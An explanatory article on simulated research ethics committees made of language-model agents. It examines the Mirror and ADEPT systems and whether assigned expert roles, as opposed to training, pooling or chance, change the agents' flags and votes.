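# Simulated research ethics committees made of language-model agents, and how far assigned roles change their judgements

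## What a research ethics committee does and how a language model is given a seat on it

A research ethics committee is a group of people who must approve a study on human beings before it can start. In the United States it is called an institutional review board, or IRB. Before deciding, its members read the protocol, which is the written plan of the study, and other documents such as the consent form. Researchers have also built simulated committees out of language models, which are AI systems that produce text in response to written instructions. One copy of a model answers as a bioethicist, another as a lawyer and another as a lay representative, and a program gathers their opinions.

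Porsdam Mann et al. (2025), in *Chat-IRB*, list inconsistency, delays and inefficiency as problems with human review. They propose language models with extra training on IRB literature and institutional records, which would screen applications and support decisions while people keep the critical judgements. Such models would assist the committee, whereas a simulated committee also imitates its members, which is only useful if the assigned roles change the models' judgements. Does a model told to act as a lawyer notice different problems, or reach a different verdict, from the same model without that instruction? If it does notice different problems, would a real lawyer notice them too?

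### What a committee reviews and what it can decide

US committees work mainly under the Common Rule, the federal policy on research with human subjects. The rule dates from 1991, had its first major revision in 2017 and governs research that federal agencies support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). Some details may soon change, because the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was working on another revision in September 2026, according to Gill's *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (2026).

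Suppose a hospital wants to test a sleep-tracking phone app on 200 teenagers with anxiety. The app records where each teenager sleeps and how often the phone lights up at night. The company that sells the app keeps the data, and each participant receives $300.

Before approving this invented study, a US board would have to check it against criteria in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations. The study must minimize risks, and those risks must be reasonable relative to the expected benefits and the knowledge the study is expected to produce. The researchers must select participants fairly. Each participant, or someone with legal authority to act for them, must give informed consent, unless the board waives it. Where relevant, the plan must include safety monitoring and privacy protections. Children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity and disadvantaged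 people need additional safeguards when they are likely to be vulnerable to pressure. For the sleep app, the board would ask who consents for a fifteen-year-old, whether the location records could identify a family, and why the hospital chose anxious teenagers when adults might be suitable.

The World Health Organization's *Standards and Operational Guidance for Ethics Review of Health-Related Research* (2011) include most of the same requirements and explain them in more detail. Research with invalid methods is unacceptable because it exposes people to risk with no possibility of benefit. Payment should not be so large that people join against their better judgement, which calls the $300 into question. The committee also considers how the research affects the surrounding community, during the study and afterwards. A US board, however, should not count the long-range effects of applying the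 results, such as effects on public policy, as research risks. If a reviewer objects that schools might one day use the app to police bedtimes, a US board should set that objection aside, while a committee following the WHO guidance might well want to discuss it. Anyone scoring a simulated reviewer therefore has to decide first which rules apply.

An IRB can approve a study, require changes before approving it, or disapprove it. Ordinarily, the full committee meets with a majority of its members present, including at least one nonscientist, and a majority of those present must approve the study. If the board disapproves it, it must give the researcher its reasons in writing and a chance to respond. The WHO allows committees to decide by vote or by consensus, where consensus means that no member finds the decision unacceptable, even if some would have preferred another.

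Low-risk studies can go through a shorter process called expedited review. To qualify, a study must fall into a category on an official list and pose no more than "minimal risk". HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines this as expected harm or discomfort that is no more likely and no greater than in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The chair or one experienced member can review a qualifying study alone, and can also review minor changes to a study that already has approval. A lone reviewer can approve a study or ask for changes, but only the full committee can disapprove it. A single language model reviewing a protocol is therefore comparable to an expedited reviewer, while a panel of models is an attempt to simulate the full committee's meeting.

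Outright rejection may be rare even there. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* (Kudaibergenova and Jain, 2026) examines all 138 applications to one public-health committee over five years. At first review the committee approved 76 outright, approved 59 provisionally with recommendations, sent 3 back for reconsideration and rejected none. A program that always answered "approve, perhaps with changes" would have matched the committee on 135 of the 138 without reading the applications. This is one committee in one country, and others may be stricter. But when decisions are this lopsided, a simulated committee's agreement with them is poor evidence that it has understood the applications.

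### Who has to sit on the committee

The Common Rule requires an IRB to have at least five members of varying backgrounds. At least one must have mainly scientific concerns, at least one must have mainly nonscientific concerns, and at least one must have no affiliation with the institution, personally or through immediate family. Members with a conflicting interest in a study cannot take part in its review, except to provide information. The board as a whole must know the applicable law and standards of professional conduct, but it does not have to include a lawyer or an ethicist.

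The World Health Organization asks for a wider membership: people with scientific expertise (including behavioural or social science), health care providers, members with expertise in law or ethics, and lay people. At least five people must be present for a decision, including one lay member and one unaffiliated member. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) quotes guidelines from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences that go further, suggesting that a committee should ideally include someone who has been a study participant. National rules, including China's, have their own membership lists. A simulated panel usually includes a bioethicist and a lawyer, which makes it more like the international lists than the US minimum.

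Committees include unaffiliated members for independence, because a hospital that gains money and reputation from research has an interest in seeing it approved, and the researcher's colleagues may find it awkward to object. Lay members tell the committee about the communities participants will come from, and the WHO wants enough of them in the room that they feel comfortable speaking. A simulated lay member isn't held back by awkwardness, but the model has no community to report on, so whatever it produces about the teenagers' lives comes from its training text and the protocol.

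Real committees do not always follow their own membership rules. In the Kyrgyz records, Kudaibergenova and Jain found no lay members taking part, although the committee's operating procedures required them. Tumilty and colleagues reviewed 38 empirical studies of membership and expertise and found little evidence on what makes a board most effective. A designer who copies the official list of seats is therefore following a convention, though there are sensible reasons for it.

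US guidance on filling those seats, published on the HHS website, distinguishes scientists from nonscientists by how their training, background and occupation would incline them to view scientific activities. A language model assigned such a role has to get that inclination from a few lines of text rather than from years of work.

### How one model becomes several members

Those lines are the role prompt, an instruction telling a language model to answer as a given kind of person. The character the prompt describes is called a persona. An agent is one running copy of the model with its own role prompt and turn to speak. A committee of six agents can be just six separate requests to the same model, each starting with a different role prompt.

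An ordinary computer program runs the meeting. In the simplest arrangement, it sends every agent the same protocol, hides each agent's answers from the others so that the reviews are independent, and then has the answers merged into one report. *BeautyGuard* (2025), a system for checking beauty-technology proposals against regulations, works this way. Its four agents (a legal interpreter, a rule checker, a precedent researcher and a risk planner) analyse a proposal separately, and the system combines their analyses into one report. The user can then ask questions that start another round among the agents.

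In a debate, the program also copies what earlier agents wrote into the next agent's prompt, so that the next agent can respond. Without this step, an agent has no access to the others' arguments. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) describes ADEPT, a toolkit that stages debates on medical dilemmas. Each agent gives an opening statement and then a rebuttal, after which all of them vote by secret ballot on a fixed set of options. The agents put their votes between markers in the text so that the program can find and count them. A separate, neutral agent writes a one-page summary.

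Role prompts vary enormously in length. A bare title might look like this (both examples here are invented):

> You are a lawyer on a research ethics committee. Review this protocol and vote.

A detailed persona can run to a page. Here is a short one:

> You are a lawyer on a research ethics committee. Your first duty is to protect the participants' legal rights. Always ask who can lawfully consent, who controls the data and who pays if someone is injured. Vote against approval if any of these questions has no answer. Do not comment on statistics. Write in short, formal sentences.

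ADEPT's personas are of the second kind. Each has a file that sets out its core principle, the theories or sources behind that principle, the questions the persona typically asks, its criteria for deciding, its style of argument and its "forbidden moves", meaning lines of reasoning it should avoid. Some files also list key texts.

This difference affects how to interpret the results. With the bare title, anything lawyerly in the review has to come from what the model associates with the word "lawyer". With the detailed persona, much of it may come straight from the instructions, which also fix part of the vote in advance. If the second agent's review includes a question about who pays for injuries, that question comes from a checklist, and an agent given the same checklist but no profession might well produce it too.

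### Telling a role's effect from chance

A role might change the wording of a review, the flags in it (the ethical problems a reviewer raises about the protocol) or the decision at the end, and it can change one without changing the others. Without a role, a model reviewing the sleep-app study might write that it is unclear who consents for the teenagers. As a lawyer, it might write that the protocol fails to establish lawful authority for consent. This is the same flag in different words. If only the lawyer agent also raises compensation for injury, the flags differ too, but both reviews may still end in approval with changes.

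The same separation is useful for human reviewers. Kudaibergenova and Jain examined the committee's verdicts, the deficiencies its letters raised, and the style of the letters, which tended to give instructions rather than advice.

To attribute a change in judgement to a role, a researcher needs a no-role control, in which the same model does the same task with the same material but without the role prompt. For a detailed persona, a second comparison that removes only the character and keeps the checklist and voting rule helps. The researcher also needs to run each version repeatedly, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different reviews (run-to-run variation).

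Two measures describe how good a set of flags is. Recall is the share of the real problems that the reviewer flagged. Precision is the share of the reviewer's flags that were real problems. Say that a group of experts has agreed on five real problems in the sleep-app protocol, and that three reviews by the same model come out as follows:

| Review | Flags raised | Real problems among them | Recall | Precision |
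|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer, first run | 6 | 4 | 80% | 67% |
| Lawyer, second run | 4 | 3 | 60% | 75% |
| No role | 5 | 3 | 60% | 60% |

The second row used the same prompt as the first, but recall fell to the level of the control in the last row. The extra problem found in the first row is therefore not good evidence that the lawyer role uncovered it. Finding out whether the averages differ by more than chance would take many runs of each version.

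Zohny's demonstration of ADEPT consists of one debate by each of two panels that share some members. The model ran at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random the choice of words is), so any difference between the debates could come from the change of members, from chance, or from both.

Recall and precision also depend on a reliable list of the real problems, and a real committee's letter is an unreliable one. Kudaibergenova and Jain judged that the Kyrgyz committee often failed to flag critical ethical deficiencies. If the committee's letter were the standard, a simulated reviewer that correctly flagged a deficiency the committee had missed would score lower on precision.

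A simulated expert's fidelity is how closely its flags, reasons and decisions match those of real experts of that kind. Even a perfect list would not establish this. A lawyer agent could achieve higher recall than the no-role control by finding faults in the statistics that most real lawyers would have left to someone else.

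## Mirror: a simulated committee with six expert roles

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai built *Mirror* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026), an ethics review system with two modes. One is a simulated committee with roles taken from a Chinese regulation. Six expert agents review a protocol, question a simulated investigator and pass their remaining concerns to a secretary agent, which writes the report. The other mode checks low-risk studies against a database of rules and uses no expert roles. Both modes rely on EthicsLLM, a language model the team trained for ethics review.

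The team tested the rule-checking mode on 100 real applications. For the committee mode, it published two of ten worked cases, so the part of Mirror that uses roles has the least supporting evidence.

### Where the six roles come from

The roles follow the National Health Commission's *Measures for Ethical Review of Life Science and Medical Research* (2023), which the commission issued together with two ministries and the national administration for traditional Chinese medicine. Under these measures, an ethics committee at a Chinese hospital, university or research institute needs at least seven members, and they cannot all be of one gender. The members must come from fields such as life science, medicine, bioethics and law, and from outside the institution. (One English translation has "social elites" for the outsiders, but the Chinese phrase simply means members of society who don't belong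 to the institution.)

Ding and colleagues turned these categories into six agents:

| Agent | What it assesses |
|---|---|
| Ethics reviewer | Compliance with basic ethical principles |
| Life sciences expert | Scientific validity, biosafety, integrity of the experiment |
| Medical expert | Participant protection, clinical risk, effects on health |
| Legal expert | Laws and regulations on research with people |
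| Disciplinary expert | Methods and standards of the study's own field |
| Social representative | Fairness, effects on society, protection of vulnerable people |

Some of these roles overlap. The life sciences expert and the disciplinary expert are both responsible for flagging a badly designed experiment, and either the medical expert or the social representative could raise a risk to frail patients. The paper describes each role in a sentence but doesn't include the full prompts, so a reader can't tell how much of an agent's behaviour comes from its instructions.

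The simulation departs from the measures in small ways. It has six experts where the law requires seven members. It also assigns each agent's gender at random, which would produce an all-male or all-female committee about 3% of the time if both genders are equally likely. Because the agents can differ in gender as well as profession, a test of the professional roles would have to hold gender constant.

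Two more agents take part. One is the secretary, who organizes the review and records the outcome but does not vote. The other plays the principal investigator (the researcher in charge of the study) and answers the experts' questions.

### The three phases of a review

Each expert first reviews the protocol independently under ten headings: whether the science is sound, whether the risks are as low as possible, consent, data protection, compensation, conflicts of interest, fairness, vulnerable participants, accountability and coordination between jurisdictions. This produces a list of concerns from all six experts.

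Every expert works through all ten headings, whatever its profession. In the invented sleep-app study, any of them would come to the $300 payment under the compensation heading and to the company that sells the app under the conflicts heading. Flagging either one would therefore be poor evidence that the roles matter.

In the second phase, the expert who raised each concern discusses it with the investigator agent. The expert explains the ethical problem, and the investigator agent clarifies the plan, defends it or offers a safeguard. The exchange can last several rounds, with the earlier arguments kept in the prompt. If the expert accepts the answer, the concern counts as provisionally resolved. If the rounds run out first, the concern goes to the secretary.

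Mirror's experts argue with the investigator but not with each other, so each role contributes separately. The legal expert, for example, never has to answer the medical expert. In Zohny's ADEPT toolkit, by contrast, agents rebut one another before they vote.

The investigator agent is also an odd substitute for a real researcher, since it knows nothing about the study beyond what is in the application. When an expert finds a gap in the plan, the investigator agent can admit the gap or invent a safeguard. If the expert accepts an invented safeguard, the report omits a real problem. If the agent admits the gap, the concern stays in the report, even when a real investigator could have resolved it with a short answer such as "yes, we have a counsellor on the team".

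In the last phase, the secretary merges the unresolved concerns into one assessment and attributes each concern to a field of expertise. The secretary also recommends changes to the protocol, extra safeguards or further review, and records any disagreement between the experts.

Members of a real Chinese committee must also vote after discussion, and a decision needs the support of more than half of all members, counting absent members in the total. They can approve the study, reject it, approve it after changes or ask to see it again after changes. Ding and colleagues describe no vote by the six experts and report no verdicts of this kind. Mirror's committee can therefore provide evidence on whether roles change the flags, but hardly any on whether they change the decision.

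### EthicsLLM and its training

The experts draw their knowledge of ethics and regulation from EthicsLLM. The Fudan team built it from Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained it further on EthicsQA, a collection of 41,218 questions with answers and written-out reasoning.

To make EthicsQA, the team gathered 22,424 ethics books, papers, regulations and expert statements. Doubao, a commercial model, then wrote several candidate questions for each paragraph. The team removed near-duplicates, and Doubao filtered out questions that were ambiguous or depended on outside context. Just over half of the final items come from books and about a tenth from regulations and guidelines.

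Models also wrote the reasoning. People reviewed samples from a larger Qwen model and kept the good ones. Doubao then imitated those examples to write reasoning for the whole collection. For each item, it was given the correct answer and told not to reveal it. EthicsLLM therefore learned from explanations that a model wrote after being given the answers, and hardly at all from records of committee deliberations. Ding and colleagues list the shortage of authentic committee archives as a limitation.

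When answering directly, EthicsLLM got 76% of the ethics questions held back from training right, compared with 65% for Qwen3-8B and 73% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. This is a good result for such a small model, but the test favoured it. The questions came from the same process as its training data, and Doubao, which had written them, also graded the open-ended answers. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, EthicsLLM dropped to 69%, while DeepSeek-R1, a much larger Chinese reasoning model, reached 83%. The team says EthicsLLM's score dropped because the borrowed reasoning didn't fit the way the underlying Qwen model reasons.

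The training also complicates any test of the roles. The legal expert and the social representative were both trained on the same 41,218 items. If either flags something that an ordinary model misses, the cause may be the role, the training, or both.

### The rule-checking mode

In Mirror's other mode there is no committee to simulate, and the task is closer to an audit. The system breaks regulations into rules with four parts: a condition, the party responsible, a word such as "must" or "may", and an action. Take the Chinese requirement on guardians' consent. As a Mirror rule, it might look like this (the wording here is illustrative):

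> If a participant lacks full legal capacity | the researcher | must | obtain the guardian's written consent.

When an application arrives, a matching program identifies the type of study and the parties involved, and collects every rule for that combination. It keeps them all because missing an obligation is worse than checking an irrelevant one. For each rule, a checking program then finds twenty possibly relevant passages in the application and keeps the best five. EthicsLLM uses the rule and these passages to decide whether the study complies, and gives a reason with references to the text. Human experts review the conditions attached to the rules, which the team found to be the most error-prone part.

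The team tested this mode on 100 real applications with identifying details removed, after experts had marked which rules each one violated. The table below shows how well each model found the violations, first with no rules or retrieved passages and then inside the rule pipeline. F1 combines recall and precision into one number between 0 and 1, and is low if either is low.

| Model | F1 without the pipeline | F1 with the pipeline | Recall with the pipeline | Precision with the pipeline |
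|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| EthicsLLM | not reported | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

EthicsLLM was trained from Qwen3-8B, so the gains from the pipeline and from the ethics training can be separated fairly cleanly. The pipeline raised the original model's score from 0.15 to 0.58, and the ethics training raised it further to 0.84, both without committee roles.

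The low scores without the pipeline partly reflect how the test works. Experts had annotated violations of specific rules, and a model without the rules had to guess which violations counted. GPT-4.1 may have made sensible criticisms that matched none of the annotations. The benchmark consists mostly of fairly standard life-science studies, so high-risk trials could be harder.

The experts also rated how professional each report was, based on its clarity, completeness and resemblance to an expert's work. EthicsLLM scored 0.79, compared with 0.25 for Qwen3-8B in the same pipeline and 0.40 for GPT-4.1. Training can evidently make a model write more like an ethics expert without an assigned role, but these ratings do not show whether it also reasons like one.

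The rule-based part of Mirror appears to be the part that real institutions have used. Fudan University's *AI-Empowered Technology Ethics Review* (2025) announced the first version, which had four rule-handling modules, and described pilots at the university and its Zhongshan Hospital. Version 2.0 followed a year later, with more attention to medical AI. By then, ten Chinese government departments had issued trial rules on the ethics review of AI, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). Fudan University's *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026* (2026) says the new version is used at the university and at a national pilot base for medical AI. Its five core functions are preliminary review, risk identification, report writing, answering questions during a review and checking that documents are complete; they do not include a simulated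 committee. The university presents the system as an aid to human committees, not a replacement for them.

### The two committee cases

For the committee mode, senior ethics experts wrote ten fictional but realistic proposals. They built in problems that no explicit rule would catch, such as conflicting obligations and risks that are hard to classify. Ethics experts were to compare Mirror's reports side by side with those of general-purpose models. Ding and colleagues present two of the ten cases, which they call representative.

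One proposal was for a study of a hereditary disease in families, in which researchers would draw up family trees and offer optional genetic testing. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 raised consent, privacy and the security of genetic data. Mirror's "genetic-medicine expert" also raised misattributed parentage, which the application did not mention. Testing might reveal that a child is not biologically related to one of the stated parents. The investigator agent had no clear plan for telling the family or offering psychological support, so the report listed the concern as unresolved.

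The other proposal was to test a traditional herbal formula on patients with a chronic condition. The formula is widely used, and Chinese law classes it as both food and medicine. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 found no major ethical concerns. Mirror's "traditional-medicine expert" asked whether anyone had evaluated the toxicity of each ingredient for these patients. The application had no evidence on harmful interactions or on who should avoid the formula, and the investigator agent couldn't supply any. Mirror marked the issue as unresolved and asked for more pharmacological information.

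Both flags would probably be useful to a human committee. Learning about misattributed parentage from a research team can harm a family, and a herb that is safe in soup may not be safe with a patient's prescription drugs.

It is less clear whether a real expert would have handled the herbal case the same way. Under the Chinese measures, committees should consider traditional practical experience when they review research on Chinese medicine. A real expert might have treated the formula's long use as part of the safety evidence, or asked for the toxicity data anyway. No such expert reviewed the application for comparison.

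It is also unclear who raised the flags, since Mirror's six roles include neither a genetic-medicine expert nor a traditional-medicine expert. Perhaps the disciplinary expert takes its speciality from the study under review, which would be reasonable, as real Chinese committees can bring in non-voting consultants on particular questions. But if so, someone, or some program, did part of the work before the review began by matching the specialist to the study. Telling a model to act as a geneticist gives it a hint about where to look.

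The paper doesn't report how many concerns the committee raised in either case, so readers can't tell whether an excellent concern was one of three or one of thirty. It also doesn't report how many of the planted problems Mirror found or missed across the ten proposals.

### What else could explain the two flags

Ding and colleagues report no control run without the role prompts, and they did not remove experts one at a time to see which flags disappeared. Instead, they compare Mirror with other models, and describe that comparison in two incompatible ways.

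In the description of the experiment, the comparison models are GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Each acts as a single expert reviewer, with the full application and the same instruction template as the committee. In the account of the results, DeepSeek-R1 has become DeepSeek-V3, and the models work "under identical committee configurations". What the cases could show depends on which description is right:

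| Difference between Mirror and the comparison models | If they were single reviewers | If they were identical committees |
|---|---|---|
| Six expert roles | yes | no |
| Six reviews instead of one | yes | no |
| Debate with the investigator | yes | no |
| Model and ethics training | yes | yes |

If the comparison models were single reviewers, the roles might have produced the extra flags, but so might the additional reviews, the debate or the training. If they were committees set up the same way, GPT-4.1 had the same expert roles and still missed the parentage problem, so the roles alone could not explain Mirror's success. Its ethics training would be the more obvious explanation. Ding and colleagues call misattributed parentage a well-documented risk, so it may well have appeared in the thousands of ethics books and papers used to build EthicsQA.

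It also matters which DeepSeek model was used. DeepSeek-R1 had scored higher than EthicsLLM on the ethics questions, so outperforming it in committee would be more impressive than outperforming DeepSeek-V3, which was not tested on those questions.

### How six reviews find more than one

Suppose a protocol has a hidden problem that a single review by a model catches with probability 0.3. If six reviews are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7⁶, or about 0.12, so the chance that at least one catches it is about 0.88. This result doesn't depend on roles, so six copies of the same reviewer with no assigned role would do just as well.

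False flags accumulate in the same way. If one review wrongly objects to some harmless feature with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one of six does so is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 0.47. A committee could reduce this by counting only the flags that at least two reviewers raise:

| | One review | Six reviews, any flag counts | Six reviews, two must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching a hidden problem | 30% | 88% | 58% |
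| Chance of flagging a harmless feature | 10% | 47% | 11% |

In a hypothetical protocol with five hidden problems and ten harmless features that might attract an objection, one review would produce on average 1.5 real flags and 1 false one, a precision of 60%. Pooling the flags from six reviews would give 4.4 real and 4.7 false ones, so the researchers would get a much longer letter in which slightly more than half of the complaints are mistaken. Requiring two reviewers to agree would raise precision to about 72%, but it would discard any concern that only one specialist noticed, and finding such concerns is the main reason to have specialists. Mirror instead uses the exchange with the investigator agent to remove false flags. The team published no false-flag rate for the committee, so how well this works is unknown.

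The 88% figure is optimistic because it assumes that all hidden problems are equally hard to find. Suppose instead that half are fairly obvious, each with a 0.6 chance of being caught in any one review, and that the model can't detect the other half. A single review still finds 30% of the problems on average, but six reviews find only about 50%, because they catch nearly all of the obvious ones and none of the rest. Agents that run on one model are likely to miss the same problems.

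Measurements from other kinds of checking show how much this varies. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had a model look repeatedly for faults in programs that had already passed their visible tests. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents that look for planted defects in an app by operating it through its screens. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), the task was to detect false statements in answers to cardiology questions. The last column below gives the simple formula's prediction from the single-review figure.

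| Study | Reviews pooled | Recall of one review | Recall of the pool | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong | 8 | 10.7% | 30.0% | 60% |
| *GUITAR-Bench*, DeepSeek model | 4 | 21.1% | 35.8% | 61% |
| *GUITAR-Bench*, GLM model | 4 | 24.7% | 45.3% | 68% |
| *ESC Cardiology Guidelines* | 3 | 35.6–41.2% | 71–80% | 73–80% |

Only the cardiology result comes close to what independence would predict, but the researchers checked only questions that at least one run had flagged. This left out errors that every run missed, which makes pooling look better than it was. In the other two studies, pooling achieved about half the predicted gain or less. Even so, recall rose by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8 without assigned professions. Pooling also produced false positives in Dong's test, where at least one of the eight readings flagged 16% of the correct programs.

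Pooling can also add mostly noise. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk ran models five times on the same code. Of the 158 findings that matched those of Snyk's own scanner, 134 appeared in all five runs. Half of the 161 other reports appeared in only one run. A committee that merged all five runs would have gained few known flaws and many doubtful reports, though some of those reports may have been real flaws that the scanner missed.

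*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) points out that any two imperfect reviewers who don't find exactly the same things will find more together than either does alone. Comparing six agents with one reviewer is therefore weak evidence that roles help, even if the six agents do better every time.

### What a test of the roles would need

Mirror's low temperature setting counts in favour of assigning roles. Mirror normally runs at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves very little randomness in the choice of words. In one of Dong's tests, a model at temperature 0 changed its verdict between readings on only 3 of 110 faulty programs. Six identical prompts in Mirror would probably have produced nearly identical reviews, so pooling them would have added little. If Mirror's experts did raise different concerns, most of the difference must have come from their prompts.

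Those prompts may contain much more than a profession, though, and a single instruction can have a large effect. Dong kept the auditor's role the same but added one sentence to its rules, telling it to look for what the visible tests did not cover. The share of faulty programs it flagged rose by 31 percentage points, and the share of correct programs it flagged rose by 21. The prompt for Mirror's traditional-medicine expert may have included a similar instruction, to check the safety of each ingredient.

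A fair control would therefore keep the model, the ten headings, the investigator and the number of agents, but replace the six roles with six differently worded prompts that name no profession. Removing one expert at a time would show which flags depend on which expert. *iCodeReviewer* (2025), a system that finds security flaws in code, includes a similar test. It uses specialized prompts for different types of flaw, and removing them lowered its F1 from 64% to 47%. This is good evidence that the specialized prompts help with code, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a role, because removing the prompts also removed the instructions on what to look for.

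Reviewing scientific papers is closer to ethics review, and the evidence there is mixed. *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (2026) used eight reviewer personas, each with its own focus, to criticise papers. The personas gave the search for criticisms some structure, but according to the study, their benefit for coverage is unproven.

*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) suggests that specialized prompts can change which problems a model raises, not just how it words them. The study compared a panel of specialized personas with three more general methods for finding limitations that a paper's authors had not stated. The general methods put 65% to 89% of their criticisms into two categories, methodology and scope, much as human reviewers do. The panel produced a very different mix, with more on fairness and reproducibility. The researchers see this as a correction of the reviewers' habits, but the mix alone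 can't establish that, since a panel told to worry about fairness will mention it whether or not the paper has a fairness problem.

The Mirror team could start with the parentage case, which would be easy to test. They could run the committee twenty times with the genetic-medicine expert and twenty times with an untitled agent in its place. If the untitled agent or one of the other five experts raised misattributed parentage about as often as the genetic-medicine expert did, the committee would not need the genetic-medicine role to find that problem.

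## ADEPT: one dilemma put to two panels with different members

In May 2025, Zohny used the debate toolkit ADEPT to change some members of a panel while keeping the rest, which Mirror's builders did not try. Two panels of six agents debated the same medical dilemma. Four personas appeared in both panels, and the other two were replaced in the second. Both panels chose the same policy, but three of the four continuing agents voted differently the second time. Each panel met only once, so chance could explain some or all of those changes.

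These panels simulate a group that sets clinical policy, not a research ethics committee. They choose between four rules for sharing out ventilators, so they have no protocol to review and no investigator to question. Nobody can calculate recall or precision, because there is no agreed list of ethical problems to compare their arguments with. Most of the panel members represent schools of moral thought, while a research ethics committee might have one ethicist.

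The question about membership does apply to research ethics committees. A hospital with a vacant seat might want to know whether adding a lawyer would change the committee's decisions or only its reasons. As with ADEPT, this would be hard to learn from single runs.

### What the persona files settle in advance

Zohny keeps each persona in a plain text file that anyone can read and edit. Here is an invented file for a consequentialist, someone who judges a policy by its results:

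| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Core principle | Choose the policy with the best expected results for everyone affected. |
| Core questions | How many people survive under each option? What are the side effects? |
| Decision criteria | Add up benefits and harms, and give each person equal weight. |
| Forbidden moves | Do not reject an option merely because it breaks a traditional rule. |

This file doesn't determine the vote, because it doesn't include the number of people each policy would save. Two agents with the same file could reach opposite verdicts if they estimated the results differently.

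A deontologist's file can be much more restrictive. Deontologists judge actions by duties, and Zohny's follows Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means to someone else's benefit. If the file forbids sacrificing one patient to help another, it rules out any policy that takes a ventilator away from a patient who still needs it before the debate starts. The consequentialist's vote is more informative because that agent can respond to what the others write.

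Four members sat on both panels: the consequentialist, a front-line intensive-care nurse, a disability-rights advocate and a virtue ethicist, who asks what a person of good character would do. The first panel also had a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, whose approach starts from relationships and the needs of dependent people. On the second panel, the deontologist and a "legal arbiter" replaced these two.

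### The ballot and the model

After the opening statements and rebuttals, the agents vote without seeing one another's votes, though Zohny publishes how each of them voted. This secrecy is useful because a language model that has five votes for one option in its prompt might simply vote the same way. Human committees use secret ballots partly to spare members embarrassment, which hardly applies here.

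All the agents ran on o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025 and has since superseded. Zohny reports a temperature of 0.7, but this setting may have had no effect, because Microsoft's documentation from that period, *Azure OpenAI reasoning models*, lists temperature among the settings that o3 does not support. Zohny may have used o3 through another service. Either way, two runs of the same debate would probably have differed in wording.

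### The ventilator case

The dilemma comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. There are 32 ventilators and 58 patients who need one, so 26 patients must go without at any given moment. Each panel had to choose one of these policies:

| Option | Who gets a ventilator | Can doctors take it away for another patient? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dynamic prognosis | The patients most likely to survive, with a new assessment every 48 hours | Yes |
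| 2. Prognosis with a weighted lottery | The patients most likely to survive; a lottery decides ties and slightly favours people from deprived areas and health service staff | Not mentioned |
| 3. One-shot allocation | The patients most likely to survive, who then keep the ventilator unless treatment becomes futile | No |
| 4. Essential-worker boost | As in option 1, with extra points for essential workers | Yes |

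Withdrawal is the most contentious feature. Under option 1, a patient who is doing badly after two days could lose the ventilator to a new arrival with better prospects, and would probably die.

The text of Option 2 never mentions withdrawal, but the agents read it as ruling withdrawal out, and several supported it for that reason. ADEPT has no step for asking whoever drafted a policy what they meant, as a human committee might have done, so the winning policy was partly the agents' own interpretation.

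### The two votes

| Option | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dynamic prognosis | Nurse, consequentialist | None |
| 2. Prognosis with a weighted lottery | Disability-rights advocate, virtue ethicist, Catholic bioethicist, care ethicist | Disability-rights advocate, nurse, consequentialist, legal arbiter |
| 3. One-shot allocation | None | Virtue ethicist, deontologist |
| 4. Essential-worker boost | None | None |

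Option 2 won by four votes to two in both debates. The nurse and the consequentialist moved from option 1 to option 2, and the virtue ethicist moved from option 2 to option 3. In the abstract, Zohny writes that four continuing personas changed their positions, but the votes show only three changes. The disability-rights advocate chose option 2 both times, although its reasons may have differed.

The two panels had the same score but differed more than it suggests. If option 2 rules out withdrawal, as the agents assumed, the first panel opposed withdrawal four to two and the second opposed it unanimously. On that reading, the nurse and the consequentialist switched from supporting withdrawal to opposing it, while the virtue ethicist moved only between two policies that both let patients keep their ventilators.

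The agents in the second debate had no memory of the first, so none of them changed its mind between debates. The nurse who chose option 1 and the nurse who chose option 2 were separate runs of the model with the same file. A shift within one debate would be easier to interpret. If the nurse's opening statement in the second debate favoured option 1 but it then voted for option 2, the arguments in between would be an obvious possible cause. ADEPT stores every statement, so anyone with the logs can check whether this happened.

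### How legal risk entered the consequentialist's calculation

In the first debate, the nurse and the consequentialist held that option 1 would save more lives overall and that safeguards could make it humane. The disability-rights advocate and the care ethicist objected to taking a ventilator away from a patient already using it, and worried about hidden bias in the survival scores. The Catholic bioethicist thought that active withdrawal came too close to intentional killing.

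In the second debate, the legal arbiter raised a different objection, claiming that options 1 and 4 risked breaking UK law and Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. According to Zohny's blog post about the experiment, the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, the consequentialist then added three harms of withdrawal to its calculation: lawsuits, lost public trust and moral injury to staff (lasting distress at having done something they believe to be wrong). This put option 2 ahead.

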